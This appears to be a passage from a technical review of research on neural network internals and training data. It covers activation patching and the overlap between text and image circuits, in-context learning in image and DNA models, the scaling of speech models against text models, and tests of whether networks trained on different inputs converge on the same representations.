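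The result depends on which prompt supplies the activations. Researchers call the prompt with the behaviour they want to explain "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". Putting corrupted activations into the clean run shows which components are necessary for the right answer, while putting clean activations into the corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. If either of two components can supply the digit 4, corrupting only one changes nothing. An experimenter who tried only this would conclude that neither matters, although restoring either one brings the answer back. If the model needs both, corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one does not repair it.

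Older experiments often set activations to zero, which can give a very different result from replacing them with values from other inputs. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, had a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, choose between two cities in questions about capitals, and selected 12 neurons, single units of its feed-forward layers. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model seems to depend on these neurons as a constant, and there is no sign that they carry information about any particular city.

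### Circuits and how much they overlap

Researchers also use patching to look for a circuit, a small set of components that suffices for most of a model's performance on one task. The components are usually neurons and attention heads (the separate attention calculations within each attention layer), and some researchers also include the connections between them. Patching them all one at a time takes too long, because even the smallest version of GPT-2 has 32,491 connections (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Researchers often estimate the effect of each patch instead. If a component's activation is a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, the estimate is (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a, where L is the model's error and ∂L/∂a is how fast the error changes as a changes. The circuit consists of the components with the largest estimated effects.

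Because these are estimates, the experimenter has to check that the circuit really does the work. The check is to run the clean prompt and replace everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b is the full model's score on clean prompts, b′ is its score on corrupted prompts, and m is its score when only the circuit has its normal activations. The score is often the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. If that preference is 5 on clean prompts, −5 on corrupted ones, and 3 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (3 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.8. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared circuits for text and images, using the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness above 0.8.

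To compare a text circuit A with an image circuit B, researchers divide the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. This is called intersection over union:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 0 for circuits with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. Two large circuits will share some components by chance, so Nikankin and colleagues corrected for the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes:

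corrected IoU = (IoU − IoU by chance) / (1 − IoU by chance)

A model with 10,000 components might have a text circuit of 700 and an image circuit of 1,500. These numbers are invented, but the proportions, 7% and 15%, are the averages that Nikankin and colleagues found. A random image circuit of this size would include 15% of the text circuit, or 105 components. Together the circuits would contain 700 + 1,500 − 105 = 2,095 different components, for an IoU of 105 / 2,095 = 0.050. If the real circuits share 300 components, they contain 1,900 different ones, and the IoU is 300 / 1,900 = 0.158. Corrected for chance overlap, the IoU is (0.1579 − 0.0501) / (1 − 0.0501) = 0.113.

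| Invented case | Shared components | IoU | Corrected IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 105 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Observed | 300 | 0.158 | 0.113 |
| Whole text circuit lies inside the image circuit | 700 | 0.467 | 0.439 |

The two circuits share 300 components, which is 43% of the text circuit and nearly three times what chance would produce, even though the overlap score is only 0.113. The last row shows that circuits of these sizes can't score above 0.439, even if the model uses every component of the text circuit for images as well.

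### How these comparisons can mislead

A model may handle two modalities in the same way even when overlap is low, because networks often have backup components. Some attention heads do little until an experimenter disables another head, and then take over much of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup heads made up for about 70% of what was lost, so the disabled head looked much less important than it was.

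Yavuz found redundancy among neurons in a second experiment, which used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* where the model must first identify Simba to reach the answer, Scar. Patching 12 neurons with activations from a question about the main character usually made the model favour the first-step answer, Simba, over the correct one. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two non-overlapping groups of these neurons could each produce the effect alone. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small networks several different circuits can reproduce a behaviour perfectly. If a model has two adequate sets of components, a search may select one for text and the other for images largely by chance.

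In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how much circuits can differ by accident. They used a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five language models. Two circuits for words of similar frequency had an IoU of between 0.39 and 0.80, depending on the model, and circuits for words of different frequencies scored only 0.01 to 0.03 lower. Because even repeated searches on the same kind of input fall well short of an IoU of 1, that is the wrong standard for comparing circuits for text and images.

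The differences between the circuits also had little to do with function. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one kind of word helped with the other kinds 81% to 97% as much as with their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the method found separate circuits with separate functions.

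Other circuits do differ in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits for the same behaviour that were not interchangeable. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming categories (diamonds are gems) with one for matching capitals to countries. The two circuits overlapped with an IoU of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap alone could not have predicted both results, so researchers need to run each circuit on the other task. Nikankin and colleagues did this with parts of their text and image circuits and found that some were interchangeable and others were not.

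Patching can also create activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two neurons whose values, plotted against each other, always lie inside a circle of radius r. If a patch combines one neuron's value from one prompt with the other's value from another prompt, the result can lie outside the circle, up to √2 × r from its centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it may switch on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The answer may then change in the way the experimenter expected, but for the wrong reason. Patching activations from a text prompt into an image prompt seems especially risky if the network represents text and images in different regions of its vector space.

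Faithfulness scores also depend on the details of the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed seven earlier studies, which all used different methods, and found that seemingly minor choices often changed the scores significantly. Scores for a text circuit and an image circuit are comparable only if the experimenter used the same method for both. Even then, changing one digit may corrupt a picture more or less than it corrupts a written sum.

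The number of tokens is harder to deal with, because a pictured sum takes up many more tokens than a written one and no single patch corresponds to the written 5. Nikankin and colleagues could match positions for the question and the answer, which were text in both versions. For the sum itself, they ignored position and compared only which heads and neurons took part. They also expected image circuits to be larger, because a component is counted separately at each position and images have more positions to cover. As the invented example shows, a difference in size limits the overlap even after the correction for chance.

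### An experiment that would isolate the input

Most of these methods start from trained models, and the training differed between modalities in several ways. To isolate the effect of the input, an experimenter would also have to control the training. Belinkov wrote in 2021 that researchers would ideally train the same model on different datasets, but that too few had done so.

To compare text and images, an experimenter could take a large collection of written passages and make a picture of each one. One copy of a transformer would train on the text and another on the pictures. Both would predict the next word of the passage, with the same number of weights, the same number of tokens per passage and no pretrained encoder. The experimenter would train each copy several times from different random weights and tune the learning rate separately for text and pictures, since a single rate distorted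 Lu and colleagues' comparison. Both copies would then answer the same questions, each in its own format. To test whether one model needs different circuits for the two formats, the experimenter would train a third network on both. If it does, its text and image circuits should overlap less than circuits found in repeated searches on text alone, and swapping them should lower performance. Any difference that remained after all these steps would very probably come from the form of the input.

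Experiments like this are rare, partly because they take so much computing. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours on graphics processors to extract their circuits, and they used models with at most 1.4 billion weights that others had already trained. The ideal experiment would add many training runs, and small models might not be good enough at the task for the result to mean much. Matching the conditions is also difficult, because with equal numbers of tokens, either the pictures are too coarse to read comfortably or the text takes up far more tokens than it needs.

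The experiment also has a more basic problem that more computing power would not solve. A picture of a written passage contains everything in the passage, including the reasoning that Levine thinks makes text so useful. The experiment would therefore test whether it matters that words arrive as pixels, but not whether a network learns less from photographs than from books. Testing that requires ordinary photographs and ordinary books, and nobody can match their content. Researchers have to choose which differences to control, and most experiments hold the architecture and perhaps the amount of computation constant while the content varies.

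## Training the same kind of network on speech, text or DNA

In-context learning means picking up a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the network's weights. A language model that reads a few invented words with their invented plurals can often supply the plural of the next one, even though its developers trained it only to predict text. This ability may come from some special property of human language, and researchers have tested that idea with images and DNA. They have also measured how fast networks learn English from recordings and from text. Each network in these experiments learns from a single kind of input.

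### The same images with different statistics

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) kept the transformer and the type of image the same and varied how the images appeared in the training data. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence contained eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. In most experiments, a character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either store the labels in its weights or, if the character had appeared earlier in the sequence, copy the label from there.

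The researchers tested in-context learning and memory separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the network four examples each of two characters it had never seen, with one character randomly labeled 0 and the other 1, and then asked it to label another example of one of them. Guessing would be right half the time. To test memory, they asked for the label of a familiar character that had not appeared earlier in the sequence, and guessing would almost never be right.

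They first varied burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear several times close together and then not at all for a long time. Words often follow this pattern. For example, a village's name may recur throughout one chapter of a novel and appear nowhere else. In the bursty sequences, the character in the final image had already appeared three times. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters appeared at random. As the share of bursty sequences increased, the network became better at learning in context and worse at remembering labels.

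In-context learning also required a large number of rare characters. When 90% of sequences were bursty, it improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and mirrored copies raised it to 12,800. It improved further when each character had several possible labels, much as a word can have several meanings. More varied handwriting also helped, which surprised the researchers because it makes every character harder to recognise. This variation hurt memory more than it hurt in-context learning.

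The two abilities competed until Chan and colleagues made some characters much more common than others. In many natural languages, the frequency of the nth most common word is roughly proportional to 1/n. When the characters' frequencies followed the same rule, one network could memorise the labels of the common characters and still learn new characters in context, though it never memorised the rare ones.

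In-context learning depended on both the architecture and the data. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward, failed to learn in context when trained on the same sequences as the transformer, even with as many weights. Transformers also failed when the data had the wrong statistics.

All these networks were trained on handwriting, so modality can't explain the differences between them. This suggests a narrower form of the input view, in which the statistics of a sequence matter but whether its items are words or pictures makes little difference. A person's visual experience is also bursty, whereas a shuffled collection of labelled photographs is not. But the experiment was simple. A convolutional encoder processed each image before the transformer did, and matching a character to one of two examples is much easier than most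 of what people ask language models to learn from a prompt.

### Why next-token prediction should produce in-context learning

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that in-context learning follows from the training objective, whatever the modality. They define it broadly, as any improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a sequence.

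Their argument starts from a perfect predictor, which knows the true probability Q of every sequence in the training data. Before it sees the token in position ℓ, its remaining uncertainty is, on average,

h(ℓ) = −⟨log Q(x_ℓ | x₁, …, x_ℓ₋₁)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for an average over sequences. A network's total training error is the sum of its errors at all positions, and this sum is lowest when the error at each position equals h(ℓ). If the statistics of the data don't depend on the position in the sequence, more context can't increase the average uncertainty, so h(ℓ + 1) ≤ h(ℓ). A network that has learned to predict well must therefore make better predictions later in a sequence, or at least no worse ones.

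The size of the improvement depends on the data. Suppose every training sequence records the flips of one coin, and that half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Before the first flip, heads and tails are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the first flip is heads, the coin is probably of the first type, the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the uncertainty falls to 0.68 bits. After many flips it approaches 0.47 bits, the uncertainty that remains even when the type of coin is known. A network trained on these sequences has to infer the type of coin from the flips so far, with its weights fixed. If all the sequences came from a single coin, earlier flips would not help predict later ones, so the network would have nothing to learn in context.

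Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on several artificial datasets of this kind, and the networks' errors approached the curves the theory predicts. With a large number of coins of different biases, for example, the excess uncertainty is about 1/(2ℓ), so it halves whenever the context length doubles. Text from the internet resembles a huge bag of coins, because each document has its own language, subject and author. Recordings, films and genomes also come from many different sources. The researchers therefore expect in-context learning in any model that learns to predict the next token of a sequence, including models of vision, sound and touch.

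Riechers and colleagues also found in-context learning in a recurrent network. Each training sequence mentioned either Mr. Dursley or Mr. Wonka, and once the name had appeared, the network could predict it after the next "Mr." This is compatible with the failure of recurrent networks on the handwriting task, because that task used new characters, whereas this network saw only the two names it had trained on. Riechers and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only sequences like those in the training data and that architecture may matter more outside them. Some in-context learning is therefore close to inevitable in every modality, but the theory does not show that a network can learn an unfamiliar task from examples.

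### A DNA model that learns unfamiliar rules

*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested this stronger ability in Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA sequences. The four letters, A, C, G and T, stand for molecules called nucleotides. The researchers compared Evo2 with versions of the Qwen3 language models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

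The researchers needed tasks that neither model would have learned in training and that four symbols could express. They chose 100 rules, each of which turns one string of eight bits into another. One rule flips every bit, so 01011100 becomes 10100011. Others reverse the string, shift it by one place, or output eight ones if the string has more zeros than ones. Each prompt gave 1 to 128 examples of a rule and then a new string, and the model had to produce all eight bits of the answer.

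For Evo2, two randomly chosen nucleotides stood for 0 and 1. If these were A and C, the example above would read ACACCCAACACAAACC, and a third letter would separate it from the next example. For Qwen3, random digits replaced the nucleotides. The researchers chose new symbols for every trial and ran eight trials for each rule. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models.

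| Examples in the prompt | Evo2, 7 billion weights | Evo2, 40 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| 32 | 29.8 | 28.9 | 27.9 | 25.5 |
| 128 | 41.0 | 41.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 |

The first row mostly reflects guessing. The correct answer to about a quarter of the questions was eight identical symbols, and with few examples the models gave such answers very often. The improvement further down the table is more informative, because always choosing the most common output in the prompt did not work any better with more examples. The models must therefore have used the relation between inputs and outputs. Accuracy in both families rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples.

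Breslow and colleagues also tested whether the 7-billion-weight Evo2 could tell if a stretch of human DNA is a promoter, a region where a cell starts to read a gene. Accuracy rose from 48.2% with one example in the prompt to 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the 16 examples, accuracy fell to 50.2%, about the same as guessing, which shows that Evo2 had learned the task from the labels.

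The two families were good at different rules. The largest Evo2 model did better at copying or changing the whole string. When the rule was to flip every bit, it was right in five of eight trials and Qwen3 14B in none. When the rule was to leave the string unchanged, Evo2 was right in five and Qwen3 in one. Evo2 also did better on rules in which two to four bits of the input affected the output. Qwen3 was better at some shifts and at rules that involve counting, such as whether zeros outnumber ones. On one shifting rule it was right in all eight trials, and Evo2 in four. The researchers point out that shifts of a single letter are extremely rare in DNA, because they can ruin an entire protein, so Evo2 may have learned to give them a low probability. That would be a clear example of the input shaping what a network learns, but eight trials per rule are too few to confirm it.

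Evo2's higher overall score is weaker evidence about DNA than it seems. With 128 examples, the two largest models differed by 7.3 points, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance could explain some of the difference. The format also favoured Evo2, whose training data was entirely long sequences of the same few letters. When the researchers put the examples in a more familiar layout, with arrows and line breaks, Qwen3 had no trouble with the rule that leaves the string unchanged. Writing the bits as 0 and 1 greatly raised its scores, though probably because it had seen similar exercises in training.

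The architectures also differ. Qwen3 is a standard transformer, whereas Evo2 uses StripedHyena 2, which mixes attention layers with convolutional ones. According to Breslow and colleagues, Evo2's developers found that this design does significantly better than an ordinary transformer on long DNA sequences. No standard transformer trained on DNA was large enough for the comparison. The largest Evo2 and Qwen3 models used similar amounts of computation in training (2.25 × 10²⁴ and 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations), but a difference between them could still come from the design, the data or both.

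The experiment is much better evidence for what the models have in common. Evo2 was trained on DNA and still learned unfamiliar rules from examples, so a network doesn't need human language to acquire this ability. DNA also lacks the human reasoning that Levine thinks explains language models' abilities. However, inferring a rule for eight bits is much simpler than diagnosing an engine, and 41% accuracy after 128 examples is unimpressive for a person or a model.

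### How much more computation speech needs

An English sentence has both a written and a spoken form, so text and speech allow a closer comparison than text and DNA. The usual approach is to train models of increasing size and measure how quickly they improve. Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI did this for images, video, mathematics and combinations of images and text in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). In every case, a transformer's prediction error fell along the same type of smooth curve as the model and the computation grew, although curves of this type can fall at very different rates for different modalities.

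Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, measured how quickly speech models improve with scale. They trained more than 50 transformers, with 20 million to 823 million weights, to predict the next unit of recorded English without any text. An encoder first converted the recordings into sequences of these units, drawn from a vocabulary of 500. They compared the speech models with Pythia, an existing family of text models.

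One of the tests contained pairs of sentences such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat", and a model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Cuervo and Marxer found that, until the scores began to level off, they followed the formula

Q ∝ C^γ

where Q is the score, C is the amount of computation in training, and γ determines how fast the score rises. For grammar, γ was 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies a text model's score by 10^0.066, or about 1.16. To get the same improvement, a speech model needs its computation to grow by a factor r such that r^0.021 = 10^0.066, which gives

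r = 10^(0.066 / 0.021) = 10^3.14 ≈ 1,400

An improvement that takes ten times the computation in a text model takes about 1,400 times in a speech model. The gap grows with the size of the improvement, because the increase for text is raised to the power 3.14, the ratio of the exponents. A speech model needs about nine times the computation to match a doubling for text, and nearly two million times to match a hundredfold increase. The difference was smaller on other tests. Matching a tenfold increase for text took about 36 times the computation on a test of whether a story's ending fits its topic, and about 500 times on a harder test of whether the ending makes sense.

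These figures come from two sets of models that differed in much more than modality. Cuervo and Marxer trained their speech models on audiobooks, talks, parliamentary debates and other recordings, while Pythia's developers used a different and much larger collection of text. The two sets also had different transformer designs and ranges of size. The speech models could process only about a dozen sentences at a time, which makes it hard to learn how the parts of a long story connect. Models that the researchers trained on short, simple stories read by a computer voice did better on both story tests than models trained on the same amount of audiobooks, so the exponent for speech depends partly on what the speakers talk about.

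### Audiobooks and their transcripts

In *GSLM2*, Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) removed many of these differences. They trained speech models on 600, 6,000 and 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, and text models on transcripts of the same recordings. At each scale, all the models used the same basic transformer and had almost the same number of weights, about 1.2 billion at 60,000 hours. The researchers tested them on the same questions, spoken for the speech models and written for the text models. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%.

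The researchers first compared two speech models that differed only in their units. One used units from an encoder called SpidR, and the other used units from its successor, SpidR 2.0. Both encoders are transformers with 90 million weights, trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, without any text, to fill in hidden stretches of sound. Each turns every 20 milliseconds of a recording into a vector and assigns it to one of 256 units. With SpidR, a separate program groups the vectors into units after training. SpidR 2.0 learns its units during training, using an extra objective that favours confident assignments and the use of many different units. It is also better at telling apart similar groups of three speech sounds, with an error rate of 2.8%, compared with 3.9% for SpidR.

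At 60,000 hours, changing the units raised the grammar score from 62.4% to 69.6%, compared with 71.5% for the text model. As the system view predicts, the change closed most of the gap between speech and text (7.2 of 9.1 points), even though the recordings, transformer and quantity of data stayed the same.

GSLM2 also changes the architecture. Different layers of an encoder preserve different aspects of speech, and GSLM2 reads units from six layers of SpidR 2.0 at once. It averages their vectors before the transformer and predicts the next unit of each layer separately. When it generates speech, a small second transformer keeps the six predictions consistent. The table shows the scores of all four models at 60,000 hours, in per cent.

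| What the model has to choose | Text | Speech, SpidR units | Speech, SpidR 2.0 units | Speech, GSLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real word over an invented one | 83.8 | 73.9 | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| A grammatical sentence | 71.5 | 62.4 | 69.6 | 71.8 |
| A story ending on the right topic | 89.2 | 75.1 | 81.0 | 84.5 |
| A story ending that makes sense | 54.6 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| A word that fits the sentence | 87.3 | 66.4 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
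| The right form of a word | 94.2 | 65.5 | 72.5 | 78.5 |
| The right singular or plural | 85.4 | 60.7 | 66.6 | 69.9 |

GSLM2 did better than the other speech models on every test, but it also used more computation. At this scale, training it took about three times as many operations as training the model with a single sequence of SpidR 2.0 units, and six times as many as training the text model. Higuchi and colleagues therefore gave the single-sequence model more computation in a smaller experiment with 6,000 hours of speech, but its scores did not improve overall. Giving GSLM2 six copies of the units from one layer did not help either. That version scored 65.3% on grammar, almost the same as the single-sequence model's 65.1%, while units from six different layers gave 67.2%. The improvement seems to come from the extra information in the other layers.

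#### Up to six million hours

The researchers then turned to conversational speech from the internet and trained models on up to 6 million hours of it, with as many as 6.5 billion weights. Transcription software supplied the text for the text models. Across five sizes of dataset, the average error on the first three tests in the table followed the formula

error = a × N^(−γ)

where N is the number of hours and a is a constant. A larger γ means that the error falls faster.

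| Model | γ | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.073 | 15% |
| Speech, GSLM2 | 0.060 | 13% |
| Speech, SpidR 2.0 units | 0.055 | 12% |
| Speech, SpidR units | 0.040 | 9% |

With SpidR units, a speech model needs roughly 10,000 times as much data as a text model to reach the same average score at the largest scale. GSLM2 reduces this to about 100 times. Most of the increase in γ (0.016 out of 0.021 before rounding) came from the better units. Reading several layers mainly lowered the error by the same proportion at every scale.

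Text has the largest exponent (top row), which still gives the input view some support. On these trends, the gap between the data that speech and text models need for the same performance keeps growing. When a text model gets ten times as much data, GSLM2 needs about 16 times its own previous amount to match the improvement, and the model with SpidR units needs about 67 times. Both models learn from speech, so an exponent measured with one set of units can't count as a property of speech. Other units may also give a different exponent from GSLM2's.

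The comparison is also not completely equal. A person, or software trained on human transcripts, has already identified the words in a transcript, and it is again unclear whether that work counts as part of the input. Text is also much more compact than speech. The text models had about 4.5 tokens for each second of speech, and the single-sequence speech models used about three and a half times as much computation as the text models to process that second.

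### Tests where text stays ahead

GSLM2 appears to have caught up with text on grammar, scoring 71.8% against 71.5%. Part of this may be due to the computer voice that reads the spoken questions. In the experiment with 6,000 hours, Higuchi and colleagues had software transcribe the spoken questions and gave the transcripts to the text model. It scored 71.0% on the transcripts, up from 66.8% on the original sentences. Transcription errors would normally lower a score, so the researchers conclude that quirks of the artificial voice make some of the questions easier. GSLM2 scored 67.2% on the same questions, about level with the text model's score on the original sentences but below its score on the transcripts.

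Scores also depend on which of a model's outputs the experimenter uses. GSLM2 has two sets of outputs that can assign probabilities to a sentence, one that predicts each layer's next change and one that it uses to generate speech. The 6,000-hour model scored 67.2% on grammar with the first set and 56.3% with the second. That difference of about 11 points is larger than most of the gaps between speech and text on this test. Higuchi and colleagues used the first set for their main results because it resembles the way they scored the other speech models.

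The last two rows of the larger table are harder to explain away, because the quirks of the artificial voice affect these questions less and there are many more of them. One row tests whether a model chooses the right form of a word, as in "He couldn't sleep last night" over "He couldn't sleeping last night". The other tests the choice between singular and plural. GSLM2 was almost 16 points behind the text model on both. The gaps were wider at 60,000 hours than at 600, but the researchers built a new set of questions for each scale, so the trend is uncertain. They also checked whether rare words caused the gaps and found that the text model was well ahead on common words too. Perhaps an ending such as "-ing" or "-s" is easier to learn as a recurring group of letters than as a short sound that changes with the speaker and the neighbouring sounds. If so, better units might still help, but nobody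 has yet shown this.

Noisier recordings bring back some of the gap in grammar. After training on 6,000 hours of English speeches from the European Parliament, GSLM2 scored 57.2% and the text model 63.9%, whereas the two had been level after as many hours of audiobooks. The gap was larger in French (69.4% against 95.0%) and German (72.3% against 88.9%). The researchers had tried to remove pairs of sentences that sound identical, which are common in French, so the grammatical difference should be audible in most of the remaining pairs. The text models learned from automatic transcripts of the same speeches, so the transcription software had already filtered out echo, background noise and differences between speakers.

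The remaining row, choosing the story ending that makes sense, is difficult for every model that learned only from this material. GSLM2 scored 63.2% even with 6 million hours of conversation. GPT-Realtime-2, an OpenAI model that accepts speech, scored 99.6% on the same recordings. The researchers asked it directly which ending was better, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large shows that the recordings contain what a model needs to answer. Commercial models like this one have learned from far more data, including a great deal of text. Text can also help smaller speech models. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (Maimon, Hassid and colleagues, 2025) found that speech models improve faster with additional computation if they start from a trained text model and learn from a mixture of speech and text.

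## Whether networks trained on different inputs form the same representations

Test scores show little about how a network organises what it has learned. A text model and a speech model might represent sentences in much the same way or quite differently, whether or not their grammar scores are equal. The convergence view is partly about this internal organisation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for that view.

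"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks trained on different data to form increasingly similar representations. The more tasks a representation has to work well for, the fewer representations qualify, so general-purpose networks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

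Two networks form the same representations if their patterns of similarity match, meaning that they place the same things close together and the same things far apart. The vectors themselves can differ, even in length. One network may use 768 numbers for a photograph of a dog and another 4,096 for the word "dog". Researchers call the degree of match between two networks' patterns their alignment.

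### Why co-occurrence could lead to the same representation

Huh and colleagues prove that networks converge in a simplified world, which consists of a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns it into a sentence. A contrastive network then learns from pairs of observations in one modality. Some pairs come from nearby moments and others from random moments, and the network has to tell them apart using the dot product of the two vectors. For the best possible network, this dot product equals the following quantity, apart from a constant:

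PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, and P(a) × P(b) is the probability that a random pair does. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. Suppose a dog barking makes up 10% of events and a ball bouncing 5%. A random pair then combines them 0.5% of the time. If nearby pairs combine them 2% of the time, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39.

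If every event has exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share either, any two images occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is therefore the same in both modalities. A vision network and a language network will learn the same similarities, although neither is trained on the other's data.

Huh and colleagues worked out similarities between colours from how often they appear together in small photographs, and compared them with those in language models. Both roughly matched how people perceive colours.

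The weakest assumption is that each event has one image and one sentence. Captions and photographs each leave things out, and Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They accept that the proof fails when a modality loses information, and suggest that the amount of information the two modalities share then limits how closely their representations can align.

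The proof also covers only contrastive learning, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a related theorem for JEPAs, networks that learn to predict the vector for one view of something from the vector for another. The theorem requires all modalities to agree on which states of the world count as a matching pair, and it also assumes that no information is lost. Balestriero and LeCun say next-token prediction does not meet the theorem's conditions because it makes a network use part of its vectors for details specific to its own modality. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), a reply from the following month, disputes one of their proofs. These theoretical results don't settle whether real language and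 vision models form the same representations, so researchers have to measure it.

### A score for five photographs and their captions

To compare a vision network with a language network, an experimenter needs items that exist in both forms, such as photographs with captions. The vision network converts each photograph into a vector, and the language network does the same for each caption. For each item, the experimenter lists the k items whose photographs are nearest to its photograph and the k items whose captions are nearest to its caption, then counts how many items are on both lists.

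| Item | Nearest photographs | Nearest captions | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a dog chasing a ball on a lawn | B, D | B, D | 2 |
| B: a dog asleep on a sofa | C, E | A, C | 1 |
| C: a cat asleep on a sofa | B, E | A, B | 1 |
| D: children playing football on a lawn | A, B | A, E | 1 |
| E: a football shirt on a sofa | B, C | B, D | 1 |

The vision network groups B, C and E because all three photographs are mostly sofa. The language network puts E near D because both captions mention football. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours in common:

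score = (2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (5 × 2) = 0.6

A score of 1 means the lists are identical. Two unrelated networks would score k / (n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items. In this example that is 2/4 = 0.5, so 0.6 is hardly better than chance.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia with k = 10, where chance would give a score of about 0.01. They scored every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with vision models, as the hypothesis predicts. But the score reached only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

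### How larger models can score higher by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons larger models can appear more aligned when they are not. First, measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities between items rather than lists of neighbours, rise as the networks' vectors gain dimensions relative to the number of items, even if the networks are unrelated. Second, researchers may compare every combination of layers and keep only the highest score. Deeper models have more combinations, so their highest score tends to be higher by chance alone.

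To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that photographs and captions no longer matched, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and found the threshold τ that shuffled data exceeds only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score is below τ. If the original score is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, for example, the corrected score is only 0.14.

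Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same Wikipedia items as Huh and colleagues. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that measures only short distances showed no alignment after the correction. The researchers concluded that networks' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

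### From 1,024 items to 15 million

A photograph in a small collection may have no close neighbours, which is why the dog on the lawn in the invented example was matched with sofas or children. In a collection of millions, the vision network might find another dog in the same pose, while the language network might find a caption about another dog chasing a ball, perhaps on a beach. Both are good matches, but they are different items, so the score falls.

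Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and the language model OpenLLaMA. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the score was 0.135. With 15 million items it was 0.008, which is still far above chance but close to no overlap. Two models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so a large collection doesn't make agreement impossible.

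The score for vision and language was stable when k, the number of nearest items compared, stayed at 1% of the collection as it grew. In a collection of 15 million, that means comparing the nearest 150,000 items, which tests agreement about broad categories. The original test also compared about 1%, the nearest ten of 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is agreement about broad categories.

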